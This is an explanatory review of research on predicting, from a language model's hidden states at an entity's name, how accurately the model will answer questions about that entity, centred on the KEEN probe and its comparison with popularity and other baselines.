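# Predicting what a language model knows about an entity from its hidden states, before it answers

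## What is being predicted, and where in the model does one look?

Large language models learn many facts about people, films, cities and companies as they are trained to continue text, but they learn more about some than others. A model will very probably give the right date when asked when the basketball player LeBron James was born. It has no facts to draw on for the basketball player Wilson Brown, because Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) made him up for *Do I Know This Entity?*, a study of how models process names they do not recognise. Most entities fall between these two cases. A model gets some facts right and others wrong about minor politicians, forgotten films and lower-division clubs, and a reader cannot tell from the answer alone whether a date of birth is correct.

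One way to measure what a model knows about an entity is to ask it questions with known answers and grade its responses, but this requires a list of such questions and many runs of the model. In *Estimating Knowledge in Large Language Models Without Generating a Single Token*, Gottesman and Geva (2024) instead use the model's hidden states as it processes the entity's name, before it writes anything, to estimate what share of common questions about the entity it will answer correctly. "Knowledge" here means only that share. For example, Pythia 12B, a model with 12 billion parameters, correctly answered a share of 0.67 of twelve questions about George Washington, so their estimator, KEEN, should give a value near 0.67 from his name alone.

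### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. GPT-2 cuts "Napoleon" into "N", "ap" and "oleon". Each token becomes a vector, a list of typically a few thousand numbers, and this vector passes through a stack of layers: 48 of them in GPT-2 XL and 28 in GPT-J, two older open models on which much of the work described below rests. The vector that the model holds for one token at one layer is a hidden state. Every layer updates it by addition:

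hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ is the hidden state after layer l. The term aₗ comes from attention, the part of the layer that brings in information from other tokens, and mₗ comes from a feed-forward network, which processes each token separately. After the last layer, the model converts the last token's hidden state into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

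In these models, each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens. The hidden state at "oleon" therefore depends on "N", "ap", "oleon" and any text before them, but not on what follows. The last entity token is the first position at which the model has processed the whole name, and a score computed there is the same whether the text goes on to ask about Napoleon's mother or his military academy.

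The words before the name do matter, however. In "When was the player LeBron James born?", half of the question precedes the entity, and the hidden state at "James" may already reflect it. Gottesman and Geva avoid this by putting the same neutral words, "This document describes", before every name. The prefix also keeps the name out of the first position of the input, which often carries biases of its own.

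To get from a hidden state to a score one trains a probe, a small classifier or regression whose input is the hidden state, while the model itself stays fixed. A common form is

score = σ(w · h + b)

The probe multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results with a constant b, and maps the sum to a value between 0 and 1 with the function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). It is trained by adjusting w and b on entities whose true accuracy has been measured, then tested on entities that were not used in training. According to *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026), for a yes-or-no property, accuracy well above the appropriate baseline implies that a flat boundary separates the two cases at that layer, but it does not show whether the model uses the corresponding direction.

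### How a model recalls a fact

The reason to expect useful information at the last entity token comes from experiments on how models complete sentences such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", where the right continuation is "Seattle". Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, ran GPT-2 XL on 1,000 factual statements under three conditions. In the first, they ran the model unchanged and stored all its hidden states. In the second, they added random noise to the vectors for the subject's tokens ("The Space Needle") before the first layer, which lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. In the third, they kept the noise but restored one stored hidden state, at a single token and layer, and let the computation continue from there. The resulting rise in the right answer's probability measures how much that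 state matters.

States near the end of the sentence, just before the answer, had a strong effect, as expected. The new finding was a second site in the middle layers, at the last token of the subject, where restoring one state at layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. Most of this effect came from the feed-forward networks, which contributed up to 6.6 points there, compared with 1.6 for attention. *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) reports a similar structure in GPT-J, except that attention in the earliest layers also has a strong effect at the last subject token, probably because the model is combining the pieces of the name there.

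Geva, Bastings and colleagues developed this into a three-step account of recall in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (2023), using about 1,200 queries for each of GPT-2 and GPT-J.

The first step is enrichment, in which the early feed-forward layers add facts about the entity to the hidden state of its last token. Geva and colleagues observed this by translating the hidden state into its top-ranked vocabulary tokens. For Joe Montana in GPT-J, these included "football", "NFL" and "quarterback". In the upper-middle layers, close to half of the top 50 tokens also appeared in Wikipedia passages about the entity, excluding common words. Switching off ten consecutive early feed-forward sublayers in GPT-2 reduced this share by about 88%, while switching off attention reduced it by less than 30%.

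In the second step, the relation (the kind of fact asked for) moves to the last position of the sentence, where the answer will appear. In the third, attention in the upper layers carries the requested fact from the entity to that position. Experiments that block attention support this order. If the last position cannot attend to the words that express the relation, the probability of the answer drops by 35% to 45%. If it cannot attend to the entity, the probability drops by up to 60%, and this effect occurs in later layers, from the middle of the model upward. In 68.2% of the GPT-2 queries, the model's eventual answer was the top token in the update that attention wrote to the last position in at least one layer. The same answer ranked about 1,000th on average in the entity's hidden state, so attention selects the requested fact from among many others.

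Later work supports this outline but complicates the last step. Ferrando and colleagues found a similar circuit in the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, a newer family of models. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) sorts attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) by what they attend to. Subject heads attend to the entity and extract its attributes, even when the question is about something else. Relation heads attend to the relation and don't favor the answer for this particular entity. Mixed heads do both, and the heads' contributions add up. The subject heads are encouraging for an entity-level score, because what they extract depends more on the entity than on the question.

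It matters, too, in what form the state holds these facts, for a probe of the kind described above can pick up only what a weighted sum can pick up. Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, asked whether one fixed linear map per relation could replace the model's own computation:

o ≈ βWs + b

Here s is the hidden state at the last token of "Miles Davis", and o is the final state from which the model produces "trumpet". W and b belong to the relation "plays the instrument" and are the same for every musician. The factor β corrects for a tendency to underestimate the size of changes. Hernandez and colleagues computed W and b from the model's derivatives at eight examples. The map reproduced the model's answer for more than half of the subjects in 48% of the 47 relations tested. It did far worse when applied to the raw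 token vectors, before the early layers had enriched them.

For the other half of the relations, such as a company's chief executive, the model often had the right answer but the map could not recover it. The unevenness persists in newer models. In *Predicting Linear Relational Decodability Without the Relation*, Rohweder, Mülthaler and colleagues (2026) found that such a map agrees with OLMo-3-7B 87.5% of the time for a country's capital but 7.5% of the time for a person's father. They attribute much of this difference to the entity's own hidden state. A readout from the prompt "is known for", which contains no information about the relation, predicts fairly well which of 28 relations the linear map will succeed on (rank correlation 0.74, where 1 is an identical ordering). Results also vary by kind of entity. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) trained linear probes to pick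 the right answer out of the whole vocabulary and scored them by the average of one divided by the answer's rank, where 1 is perfect. The scores at the best layer were 0.69 for people, 0.58 for companies and 0.44 for films.

All this makes it reasonable to look for knowledge at the last entity token, but it does not yet show that one can read off *how much* a model knows. A linear map that yields "trumpet" identifies a fact the state contains, whereas a knowledge probe needs a sign of how many facts are there and whether they are right. Moreover, Geva and colleagues and Hernandez and colleagues kept only queries that the models answered correctly, so their experiments do not show what the hidden state looks like when there is nothing to recall, as with Wilson Brown. A state that contains few facts is plausibly recognisable as such, but this needs a separate test.

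### Scores for entities, questions and answers

Three kinds of prediction in this literature have similar names but differ in how much text the model has processed when one computes the score. For example, the text might be "Napoleon", followed by a question about which military academy he attended, and then the model's reply.

A score taken at "oleon" is an entity-level estimate, so it is the same for every question about Napoleon. In Gottesman and Geva's example, their probe might predict 55% accuracy on questions about Napoleon without revealing that the model will fail on the one about the military academy.

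A score taken at the end of the question, before the first word of the reply, is a question-level estimate. By then, the last position encodes the relation and, if the account above is right, the answer or the lack of one. The estimator has more information, but its estimate applies only to this question. Asking the model directly can also give a question-level estimate, without a probe. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (2026) uses a prompt that asks the model whether it knows the answer to the question that follows, and tells it to reply "Yes" only if it is sure.

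Once the name of an academy has been written, the task is to check whether that answer is correct. *LUMOS* (2026) trains a probe to do this. It pairs each question with one correct and one incorrect answer, and the probe learns to tell correct answers from incorrect ones using the hidden state at the last token of the combined question and answer. A model could do well at this and badly at the other two tasks, just as a person may recognise a name they could not have produced. Good results on checking answers are therefore weak evidence about what one can predict from the entity's name.

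### Pearson correlation and AUROC

An entity-level estimate predicts the share of questions about an entity that the model will answer correctly. Researchers usually grade it by Pearson correlation, which runs from -1 to 1 and measures how closely two quantities follow a straight line. For example, suppose a probe gives four entities scores of 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and the model's true accuracies on them are 0.2, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.8. The averages are 0.45 and 0.5. Multiplying each score's difference from its average by the matching accuracy's difference from its own, then adding the four products, gives 0.08. Dividing that by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared differences, √(0.05 × 0.2) = 0.1, gives a correlation of 0.8. The scores span only half the range of the accuracies, but this does not lower the correlation, so a probe can be graded highly even if a score of 0.6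 does not mean 60% correct.

A question-level estimate usually predicts a yes or a no, and the standard metric is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Suppose the model answers two questions correctly, with probe scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and three incorrectly, with scores of 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct answer with an incorrect one, and the correct answer has the higher score in all but one (0.6 against 0.7), so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5. Like Pearson correlation, AUROC doesn't measure whether the scores are calibrated probabilities. The two metrics are on different scales, so a correlation of 0.6 can't be usefully compared with an AUROC of 0.8.

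### Early work on questions

Estimates for individual questions came first. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), an Anthropic study of models with up to 52 billion parameters, distinguished judging a question from judging an answer. P(True) is the probability a model assigns to a proposed answer being correct. P(IK), for "I know", is a trained estimate of the probability that the model will answer the question correctly, made without a proposed answer.

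"Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know" sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training set 20 times with the label "I know" and 10 times with "I don't know". The paper then trained an extra output on the last token of the question to predict P(IK), the probability that the model knows the answer. The whole model was retrained along with this output, so P(IK) is not a probe in the strict sense. On new trivia questions, the largest model reached an AUROC of 0.864. Trained only on trivia, it scored 0.928 on arithmetic but only 0.606 on predicting the last word of a passage. Adding such passages to the training data raised the last-word score to 0.853.

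P(IK) also depends on what is in the prompt. It was 18% for a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, and 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Kadavath and colleagues credit Owain Evans with pointing out that guessing can be labeled as knowledge. If a model is asked to name a composite number between 1 and 100 and picks integers at random, it will be right about three times in four and appear to know something.

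In *On Early Detection of Hallucinations in Factual Question Answering*, Snyder, Moisescu and Zafar (2023) trained small classifiers to detect hallucinations from a model's internal activity at the end of the question, before the answer begins. They did not change the models themselves. Their questions covered general trivia and three specific relations: capitals, company founders and places of birth. In one example of a hallucination, Falcon-7B continued "Tsar Peter I was born in" with "1984" and a degree from the University of Rijeka.

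Classifiers trained on the feed-forward activations of the last layer reached AUROCs between 0.64 and 0.82 across six models, compared with 0.59 to 0.72 for classifiers trained on the model's next-token probabilities. The classifiers are very unlikely to have relied on a revealing first word, since 96% of the replies began with a line break. Snyder and colleagues had good reason to prefer AUROC to accuracy, because Falcon-40B got only 6% of the birthplace questions right, and a useless detector that always predicted failure would have been 94% accurate.

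The approach has since spread to larger models and other kinds of task. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, found that linear probes read after the question predict success in models of 7 to 70 billion parameters better than the confidence those models state in words. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.881 for predicting whether the first attempt at each of 444 programming problems will pass its tests. Prompt length alone gives 0.657, so much of such a score may come from the question rather than the model.

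Kadavath and colleagues also worried that P(IK) might measure how hard a question is in general. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models trained on different data, using only the trivia questions that one model got right and the other got wrong (650 in one direction and 826 in the other). Each model's average P(IK) was higher on the questions it got right, at 0.463 versus 0.408 for the first model and 0.477 versus 0.409 for the second. P(IK) therefore depended partly on the particular model, but the difference on these questions was about six percentage points.

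## How is a probe for entity knowledge built, and how accurate is it?

P(IK) and the classifiers that followed it take the text of a question and score only that question. KEEN (Knowledge Estimation of ENtities) takes only an entity's name and outputs one number meant to hold for any question about the entity. Gottesman and Geva report results for six open models: GPT-2 XL, Pythia with 6 and 12 billion parameters, LLaMA 2 with 7 and 13 billion, and Vicuna 13B, a LLaMA model trained further for conversation. They also tried Vicuna 7B but dropped it because it answered questions poorly and behaved inconsistently.

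### The two targets

To train a probe, one first has to measure what the model knows in the ordinary way, by asking. For an entity with n questions, the first target is

accuracy = (questions answered correctly) / n

Pythia 12B's 0.67 for George Washington is 8/12. The twelve questions included his city of birth, his religion and his father's name.

The second target is the FActScore of a biography that the model writes. An automatic procedure splits the biography into separate claims, and the FActScore is the share of those claims that the person's Wikipedia page supports. Pythia 12B's biography of Washington contained 35 claims and scored 0.74, which corresponds to 26 supported claims. The claim that he was the first president counted as supported, but the claim that he was educated at the College of William and Mary did not.

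These targets should be related, but they can differ because the examiner chooses the facts in a quiz, while a biography is scored only on the facts the model includes. A model that generates only safe statements, such as that Washington "was a military man", can earn a high FActScore even if it has learned little about him.

### From a name to a score

To score George Washington, KEEN runs the model on the text "This document describes George Washington" and takes the hidden states at the last token of his name. It uses three neighboring layers centered three quarters of the way up the model, which are layers 35, 36 and 37 in the 48-layer GPT-2 XL. Gottesman and Geva chose this region because models often extract an entity's attributes there and because earlier studies had found the attributes easier to separate in those layers.

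Some of the numbers in a hidden state vary over a much wider range than others, so the next step puts them all on one scale:

scaled value = (value − minimum) / (maximum − minimum)

The minimum and maximum are the extremes of that number, at that layer, over a set of entities. If a number runs from −2 to 3 across the entities and equals 1 for Washington, its scaled value is 3/5 = 0.6. KEEN then averages the three scaled vectors position by position. With scaled values of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 at the three layers, the average is 0.6. This gives a vector z of the same length as one hidden state, and the probe computes

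score = σ(θ · z)

Here θ holds one weight for each position in z, and σ is the same function as before. Training adjusts θ to reduce the squared difference between score and target. If the weighted sum for Washington starts at 0, the score is 0.5 and the squared error is (0.67 − 0.5)² ≈ 0.029. Training would push the sum toward 0.69, where σ gives 0.67, but the same weights must also fit the other entities, so the sum may stop short of 0.69. When Gottesman and Geva left out σ, the scores clustered around 0.5 and missed most of the signal.

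They also trained two variants that are easier to interpret. The first multiplies each hidden state by the matrix the model uses to choose its next token. The probe's input then has one number per vocabulary token (32,000 in LLaMA 2) instead of one per hidden-state dimension. This adds no information about the entity, but each of the probe's weights now corresponds to a readable token. The second variant keeps only the k tokens with the largest weights, positive or negative, and trains a new, much smaller probe on those. Most of the results use k = 50.

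### The questions

Gottesman and Geva took 3,472 entities from PopQA, a public set of factual questions, and wrote templates to turn entries in the Wikidata database into more questions. For example, the entry (Napoleon, place of birth, France) becomes a question about where Napoleon was born. The templates cover 42 relations, 26 more than PopQA had. They report an average of 5.3 questions per entity, but their question counts add up to 19,148, or 5.5 per entity. They assigned 2,223 entities to training, 555 to validation and 694 to testing, with no overlap.

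The probe for LLaMA 2 7B has 4,096 weights but only 2,223 entities to learn from, and the vocabulary variant has 32,000 weights. A linear function with more weights than training examples can fit those examples almost perfectly and still predict poorly on new ones, so the probe's accuracy has to be judged on unseen entities. To limit overfitting, Gottesman and Geva penalized large weights and kept the version of each probe with the highest correlation on the validation entities.

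The grading is generous. Each question has several versions, which accept alternative names and answers at different levels of detail. The model gets full credit if its reply to any version contains an accepted answer, even if it fails most of the others.

The relations are also unevenly spread. More than half of the entities have a question about genre, and between 1,100 and 1,200 have one about a director, screenwriter or producer, but only 218 have one about a spouse, so the data lean toward films and other creative works. Some questions may also be faulty, because the published template for place of death, listed for 343 entities, is a question about where the person was *born*. If this is not just a misprint in the list, models were marked wrong for correct answers to those questions.

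### Results on unseen entities

The table shows the Pearson correlation between predicted and measured accuracy on the test entities. The last two columns are baselines, which apply the same kind of probe to other parts of the model.

| Model | KEEN, hidden states | KEEN, vocabulary | KEEN, 50 tokens | Last attention output | Last feed-forward output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
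| Pythia 6B | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 |
| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.48 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| Vicuna 13B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.49 |

With 694 test entities, the 95% confidence interval around 0.64 is about 0.59 to 0.68, so the sampling error is small. In every model tested, the probe clearly detects something that varies with accuracy.

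A developer could use the probe's scores to sort a large list of entities into better and worse known, but the scores would be a poor basis for a decision about any single entity. The correlation of 0.64 means that the score accounts for 41% (0.64 squared) of the variance in accuracy between entities. Across the six models, this share ranges from 34% to 46%. For LLaMA 2 7B, the mean squared error on the test entities is 0.051. Its square root is 0.23, so a typical prediction is off by about 23 percentage points.

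Gottesman and Geva compare KEEN with two baselines adapted from Snyder and colleagues. One uses what attention adds to the hidden state in the last layer, and the other uses what the feed-forward network adds there. Snyder and colleagues read this activity at the end of a question to detect hallucinations, but Gottesman and Geva read it at the end of the entity's name and train the baselines on average accuracy. KEEN beats the attention baseline by 0.04 to 0.08 and the feed-forward baseline by 0.09 to 0.14. A third baseline, the entity's popularity, does worse than both.

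Gottesman and Geva take this as further evidence that models gather knowledge about an entity in its hidden states. The comparison is only weak evidence for this, because all three probes read the same token. A hidden state is the running total of every update made so far, whereas each baseline contains a single update, so we would expect the total to be more informative. Attention alone also reaches at least 86% of KEEN's correlation in every model.

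### Which layers carry the signal

To check their choice of layers, Gottesman and Geva retrained the vocabulary variant on other layers of two models. The exact choice hardly matters as long as the layers come late enough. The standard three layers gave a correlation of 0.64 in both Pythia 12B and LLaMA 2 7B, while the last three gave 0.64 and 0.63, respectively. Five layers also gave 0.64. A single layer gave 0.64 in LLaMA 2 7B but 0.60 in Pythia 12B.

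The first three layers gave lower correlations, 0.50 for Pythia 12B and 0.45 for LLaMA 2 7B. This fits the account of recall in which the early layers add facts to the entity's hidden state step by step. But 0.50 is high for layers where this process has barely begun. These layers mostly contain the pieces of the name and the early results of combining them, and a probe could learn a good deal from those alone, such as whether a string looks like a film title. Most of KEEN's correlation may therefore be available before the model has recalled much about the entity, with the later layers adding 0.14 in one model and 0.19 in the other.

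### What the 50 tokens show

The smallest probe that performs well uses only 50 numbers per entity, one per token, and reaches correlations of 0.48 to 0.64. With ten tokens, the correlation drops to between 0.26 and 0.44, depending on the model. Beyond 50 tokens, each additional token improves the correlation less.

The tokens with positive weights, which raise the predicted accuracy, are mostly meaningful words. For Pythia 12B they include "Senator", "Players", "Statistical" and "nationality", and for Vicuna 13B "Movie", "athlet", "kick" and "GitHub". The tokens with negative weights are mostly fragments, numbers and abbreviations, such as "lys", "16", "istema" and "ppings". Gottesman and Geva found that the negative tokens tended to rank above the positive ones in the hidden states of entities on which the models got everything wrong, and below them for entities on which the models got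 everything right.

They suggest that the hidden state of a poorly known entity contains little information, which they call a "hole", and so promotes tokens with little meaning. This agrees with Geva and colleagues' finding that the hidden states of well-known entities promote related words, such as "quarterback" for Joe Montana. The interpretation would also explain how a weighted sum can measure how much the model knows about an entity without identifying any single fact.

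However, the probe may be detecting the kind of entity rather than how much the model knows about it, since the positive tokens "Senator", "Players" and "Movie" name kinds of entity. In Vicuna 13B, the films with high values for "Movie" include *Iron Man 3*, with an accuracy of 0.63, and *Friday the 13th Part 2*, with 0.88, while the average over all entities is 0.45. A probe can score well by learning that this model does better on films than on other things, regardless of what it knows about a particular film. The tokens are also only loosely tied to their meanings. The entities with high values for "athlet" include a basketball team, a football club and *The Cowboys*, and those for "Players" include *Moneyball*. Gottesman and Geva picked these examples to illustrate clusters of knowledge, so we can't tell from them how often the probe relies on the kind of entity.

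### Scores that are too high and too low

KEEN's scores cover a narrower range than the accuracies they predict. For Pythia 12B, the average score follows the line

score = 0.28 + 0.44 × accuracy

so entities on which the model gets everything wrong still receive 0.28 on average, and those on which it gets everything right receive 0.72. For Vicuna 13B, the scores run from 0.32 to 0.68. The probe overrates little-known entities and underrates well-known ones, and the other models follow the same pattern. Gottesman and Geva suggest that a more complex predictor may be needed to capture the full range.

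Much of this pattern would appear even with a flawless linear probe. If the scores are perfectly calibrated, so that entities with a score of 0.6 have an average accuracy of 60%, the slope of the line equals the squared correlation. This is because a predictor with incomplete information has to stay close to the average. For Pythia 12B, the squared correlation is 0.64² = 0.41, close to the observed slope of 0.44. For Vicuna 13B, it is 0.60² = 0.36, which matches the observed slope. The narrow range is therefore expected at these correlations, and is weak evidence about whether a more complex probe would do better.

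The scores may also be too high overall. At the average accuracy, a calibrated probe's line should give a score equal to that accuracy. Pythia 12B's average accuracy is 0.35 in the paper's table of example entities, but the line gives 0.43 there. If the test entities have a similar average, the scores are about 8 points too high overall, compared with about 3 points for Vicuna 13B. This may be because Gottesman and Geva kept the version of each probe with the highest correlation, and adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the correlation. Anyone who wants to act on a threshold, such as looking up a source if the score is below 0.5, should first recalibrate the scores on entities with known accuracy.

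### How high could the correlation go?

The model's measured accuracy on each entity, treated so far as its true accuracy, is an estimate from a handful of questions. Suppose a model could answer exactly two thirds of all reasonable questions about Washington. On twelve random questions, it would get eight right on average, but the share would vary between sets with a standard deviation of √(0.67 × 0.33 / 12) ≈ 0.14. With 5.3 questions, the standard deviation would be 0.20. No probe can predict this sampling noise, which lowers the correlation between even a perfect probe's predictions and the measured accuracy.

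If p is the true share of facts the model knows about an entity, and the n questions count as independent random draws, the variance due to chance is p(1 − p)/n. Its maximum, at p = 0.5, is 0.25/5.3 = 0.047, which is close to the mean squared error of 0.051 for the LLaMA 2 7B probe. Noise in the measured accuracies could account for that much of the error only if the model knew exactly half of the facts about every entity, in which case the probe would have no differences between entities to predict.

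A more realistic figure needs the average accuracy, which is available for Pythia 12B. The calculation has three steps.

The first step is to bound the total variance of measured accuracy. A probe's mean squared error is at least this variance times (1 − r²), where r is the correlation between the probe's predictions and measured accuracy. The vocabulary probe has a mean squared error of 0.053 and a correlation of 0.64, so the variance is at most 0.053/0.59 = 0.090.

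Next, one separates real differences from luck. A single right-or-wrong answer with an average of 0.35 has a variance of 0.35 × 0.65 = 0.2275. Part of it, B, comes from differences between entities, and the rest, W, from luck within an entity. Averaging over 5.5 questions shrinks the luck but leaves the differences intact:

B + W = 0.2275

B + W/5.5 = 0.090

The solution is W ≈ 0.168 and B ≈ 0.059.

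A perfect probe would predict all of B and none of the noise, so its correlation with measured accuracy would be √(0.059/0.090) ≈ 0.81. On these assumptions, about a third of the variance in measured accuracy is noise. KEEN explains 41% of the total variance, which is roughly three fifths of the variance that isn't noise, and leaves about two fifths of it unexplained.

The assumptions are rough. The total variance of 0.090 is an upper limit, and a smaller value would lower the ceiling. The uneven number of questions per entity would also lower it, because entities with only two or three questions have noisier accuracies. The ceiling may be lower still if answers about one entity depend on each other. For example, a model that has confused two people with the same name will get several questions wrong at once. But the ceiling could also be higher, because the questions are not random draws.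 Films tend to get the same questions, some of them easy, so a probe that recognizes a film could predict part of what the calculation treats as luck. The ceiling for Pythia 12B is probably near 0.8, but this estimate could be off by a fair amount in either direction.

### Biographies

For the second target, Gottesman and Geva trained separate probes on the FActScores of biographies by Pythia 12B and Vicuna 13B. The correlations were 0.77 and 0.66, higher than for questions, but the probes are not necessarily better. A biography with 35 claims gives a more precise measurement than five questions do, at least if the claims are reasonably independent, so less of the variance is noise that a probe can't predict.

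The test was also small. Gottesman and Geva use a set of 500 people and assign a fifth of each dataset to testing, which should leave 100. Their p-values do not fit that number. The p-value of a correlation depends only on its size and on the number of cases n, through the statistic

t = r√(n − 2) / √(1 − r²)

For Vicuna 13B, the paper reports r = 0.66 and p = 4.0 × 10⁻⁶, which together imply a sample of about 40 people. The other correlations for Vicuna 13B imply the same sample size, and those for Pythia 12B imply about 50 people. The same calculation for the question results gives around 770 entities, while the paper lists 694, a gap too small to matter. With so few people, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation is 0.63 to 0.86 for Pythia 12B and 0.44 to 0.81 for Vicuna 13B.

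These intervals are too wide to rank the methods. On biographies, the attention baseline reaches 0.77 for Pythia 12B, the same as KEEN, and 0.65 for Vicuna 13B, 0.01 below KEEN. Only the feed-forward baseline is clearly lower, at 0.61 and 0.49. The paper's statement that both baselines consistently do worse than KEEN is therefore true for questions but not for biographies.

A stricter test takes the probes trained on questions and applies them to biographies without retraining. Only one person in the biography set is also among the training entities. The hidden-state probes reach a correlation of 0.60 with FActScore for Pythia 12B and 0.62 for Vicuna 13B, compared with 0.55 and 0.50 for attention. The 50-token probes drop more, to 0.40 and 0.48.

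This is some of the best evidence that KEEN measures more than the quirks of its question set. The two tasks differ in format and grading, and the second set contains only people, so a probe could not predict accuracy there just by telling broad types of entity apart, such as films and footballers. It could still use the difference between politicians and actors, if the model writes more accurately about one group than the other.

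It is again unclear how many people the result is based on. Gottesman and Geva say they used all 500, but the p-value they report, 3 × 10⁻⁷, fits a correlation of 0.60 among about 60 people. With 500 people, it would be around 10⁻⁵⁰. The 95% confidence interval excludes zero in both cases, at 0.54 to 0.65 with 500 people and 0.41 to 0.74 with 60.

When applied to biographies, the question-trained probe is better at ranking people than at predicting their actual scores. For Pythia 12B, its mean squared error is 0.074, compared with 0.014 for the probe trained on biographies, which means a typical error of 0.27 instead of 0.12. For Vicuna 13B, the difference is smaller (0.050 against 0.039). One could use the question-trained probe to tell which of two people a model writes about more reliably, but estimating the share of correct claims would require training or recalibrating a probe on biographies.

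### What it costs

Once trained, KEEN needs one run of the model on a short text, followed by one weighted sum. Gottesman and Geva estimate that asking the model an average of 5.3 questions instead takes between 5.3 and 27 times as long, because each answer requires one to five runs, depending on its length in tokens. Training a probe took between 1 and 30 minutes on one data-center graphics processor.

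These figures leave out the work of labeling. Before training, the model has to answer some 15,000 questions about the 2,778 training and validation entities. At the stated savings per entity, the probe makes up for this work only after about 3,000 further entities. For a developer screening a few hundred names, asking the model directly takes less work. The probe's main advantage is that it does not need known answers for the new entities, since those answers may not be in any database if the entities are obscure. Checking biographies takes even more work than asking questions, because a person or program has to extract and verify dozens of claims in each one.

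It is fair to compare KEEN with asking the model fewer questions. Under the assumptions used for the ceiling above, the model's results on four questions about an entity would correlate at about 0.62 with its accuracy on a separate set, and its results on five at about 0.65. So for Pythia 12B, one run of KEEN predicts accuracy about as well as four or five graded questions. That is a good result for a single pass through the model, but a short quiz can easily match it where the answers are known.

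Unlike an entity-level score, a quiz also shows which facts are missing. KEEN also cannot score a question without a named entity, such as how exercise influences mental health. Other probes use the same kind of hidden state to predict something broader or narrower. *Toward a Gricean Retreat* (2026) also applies a linear probe to the last token of an entity's name, but predicts only whether the entity is real or invented. *Token Knowledge* (2025) predicts, before the model writes anything, whether a specific token will appear in its output. It reports that training on a few dozen prompts raises the accuracy of these predictions from about 60% to over 90%. A specific token is much closer to a specific fact than an average over five questions is, but this method requires knowing which token to look for.

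## Does the estimate measure anything beyond the entity's popularity?

Models answer more accurately about entities that appear often in their training text. A probe trained to predict accuracy could do this well by separating familiar names from unfamiliar ones, without detecting any knowledge of facts about them. KEEN's scores would then add little to a public popularity measure, such as the entity's Wikipedia page views.

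Even a perfect knowledge probe would give popular entities higher scores on average, because repetition in the training text is one reason a model knows a fact. A probe measures something beyond popularity if it can separate two equally popular entities when the model knows one much better than the other.

### How well popularity predicts accuracy

KEEN's entities come from PopQA, a dataset that Mallen, Asai and colleagues built to study this relationship in *When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022). They sampled facts from Wikidata, turned them into about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, and recorded the monthly Wikipedia page views of the entity in each question. They tested ten models, ranging from 1.3 billion parameters up to GPT-3, and the best version of GPT-3 answered 35% of the questions correctly.

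Within each relation, accuracy correlated with the logarithm of page views, at about 0.1 for the smallest GPT-Neo model and about 0.4 for the best GPT-3 model. Larger models improved mostly on popular entities. On the 4,000 least popular questions, models with 6 and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16% right, and GPT-3 got only 19%. Accuracy rose clearly with popularity for questions about a film's director, but not for questions about an entity's country, which models can often guess from the name.

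A correlation of 0.4 with a single right-or-wrong answer is enough to be useful. Mallen and colleagues built a system that looks up a passage only when the entity's popularity falls below a threshold. It improved results on PopQA by up to 10% and halved the cost of using GPT-3. Gottesman and Geva propose using KEEN to decide when to look up a passage, so popularity is an alternative to the probe in practice as well as in theory.

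Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, measured exposure more directly by counting the training documents that mention both the entity in a question and the entity in its answer. They reported strong correlational and causal links between this count and accuracy in models with up to 176 billion parameters. They also estimated that models would have to be many orders of magnitude larger to do well on questions with little support in the training text.

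Newer models still show the effect, though unevenly. *Beyond Questions* (2026) tested three models on 600 entities and measured popularity by the number of Wikidata statements about each entity. From the least to the most popular group, DeepSeek V3.2's recall (the share of reference facts it produced) rose from 0.35 to 0.47, and its precision (the share of its output that was right) rose from 0.37 to 0.48. GPT-5.4's recall rose from 0.34 to 0.47, but only in the most popular group, and its precision fell from 0.69 to 0.62. Llama 4 Scout's recall stayed near 0.09 in every group.

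*LUMOS* offers a cleaner comparison because it uses the OLMo 2 models, whose training text is public. It searched the whole text for entity names and compared frequent entities with entities that appear exactly once. On four-choice questions, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 87% on the frequent entities and 54% on those that appear once, and the 32-billion-parameter model scored 92% and 68%. The gap was smaller in the larger model, 24 points instead of 33, but how often an entity appears in the training text still matters a good deal at that scale.

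### KEEN against page views

Gottesman and Geva compared their probe with an entity's total Wikipedia page views between 2000 and 2023. Across the six models, page views correlated with question accuracy at 0.25 to 0.32, while the probe's estimates correlated at 0.58 to 0.68. They conclude that popularity captures general trends but often predicts poorly for individual entities.

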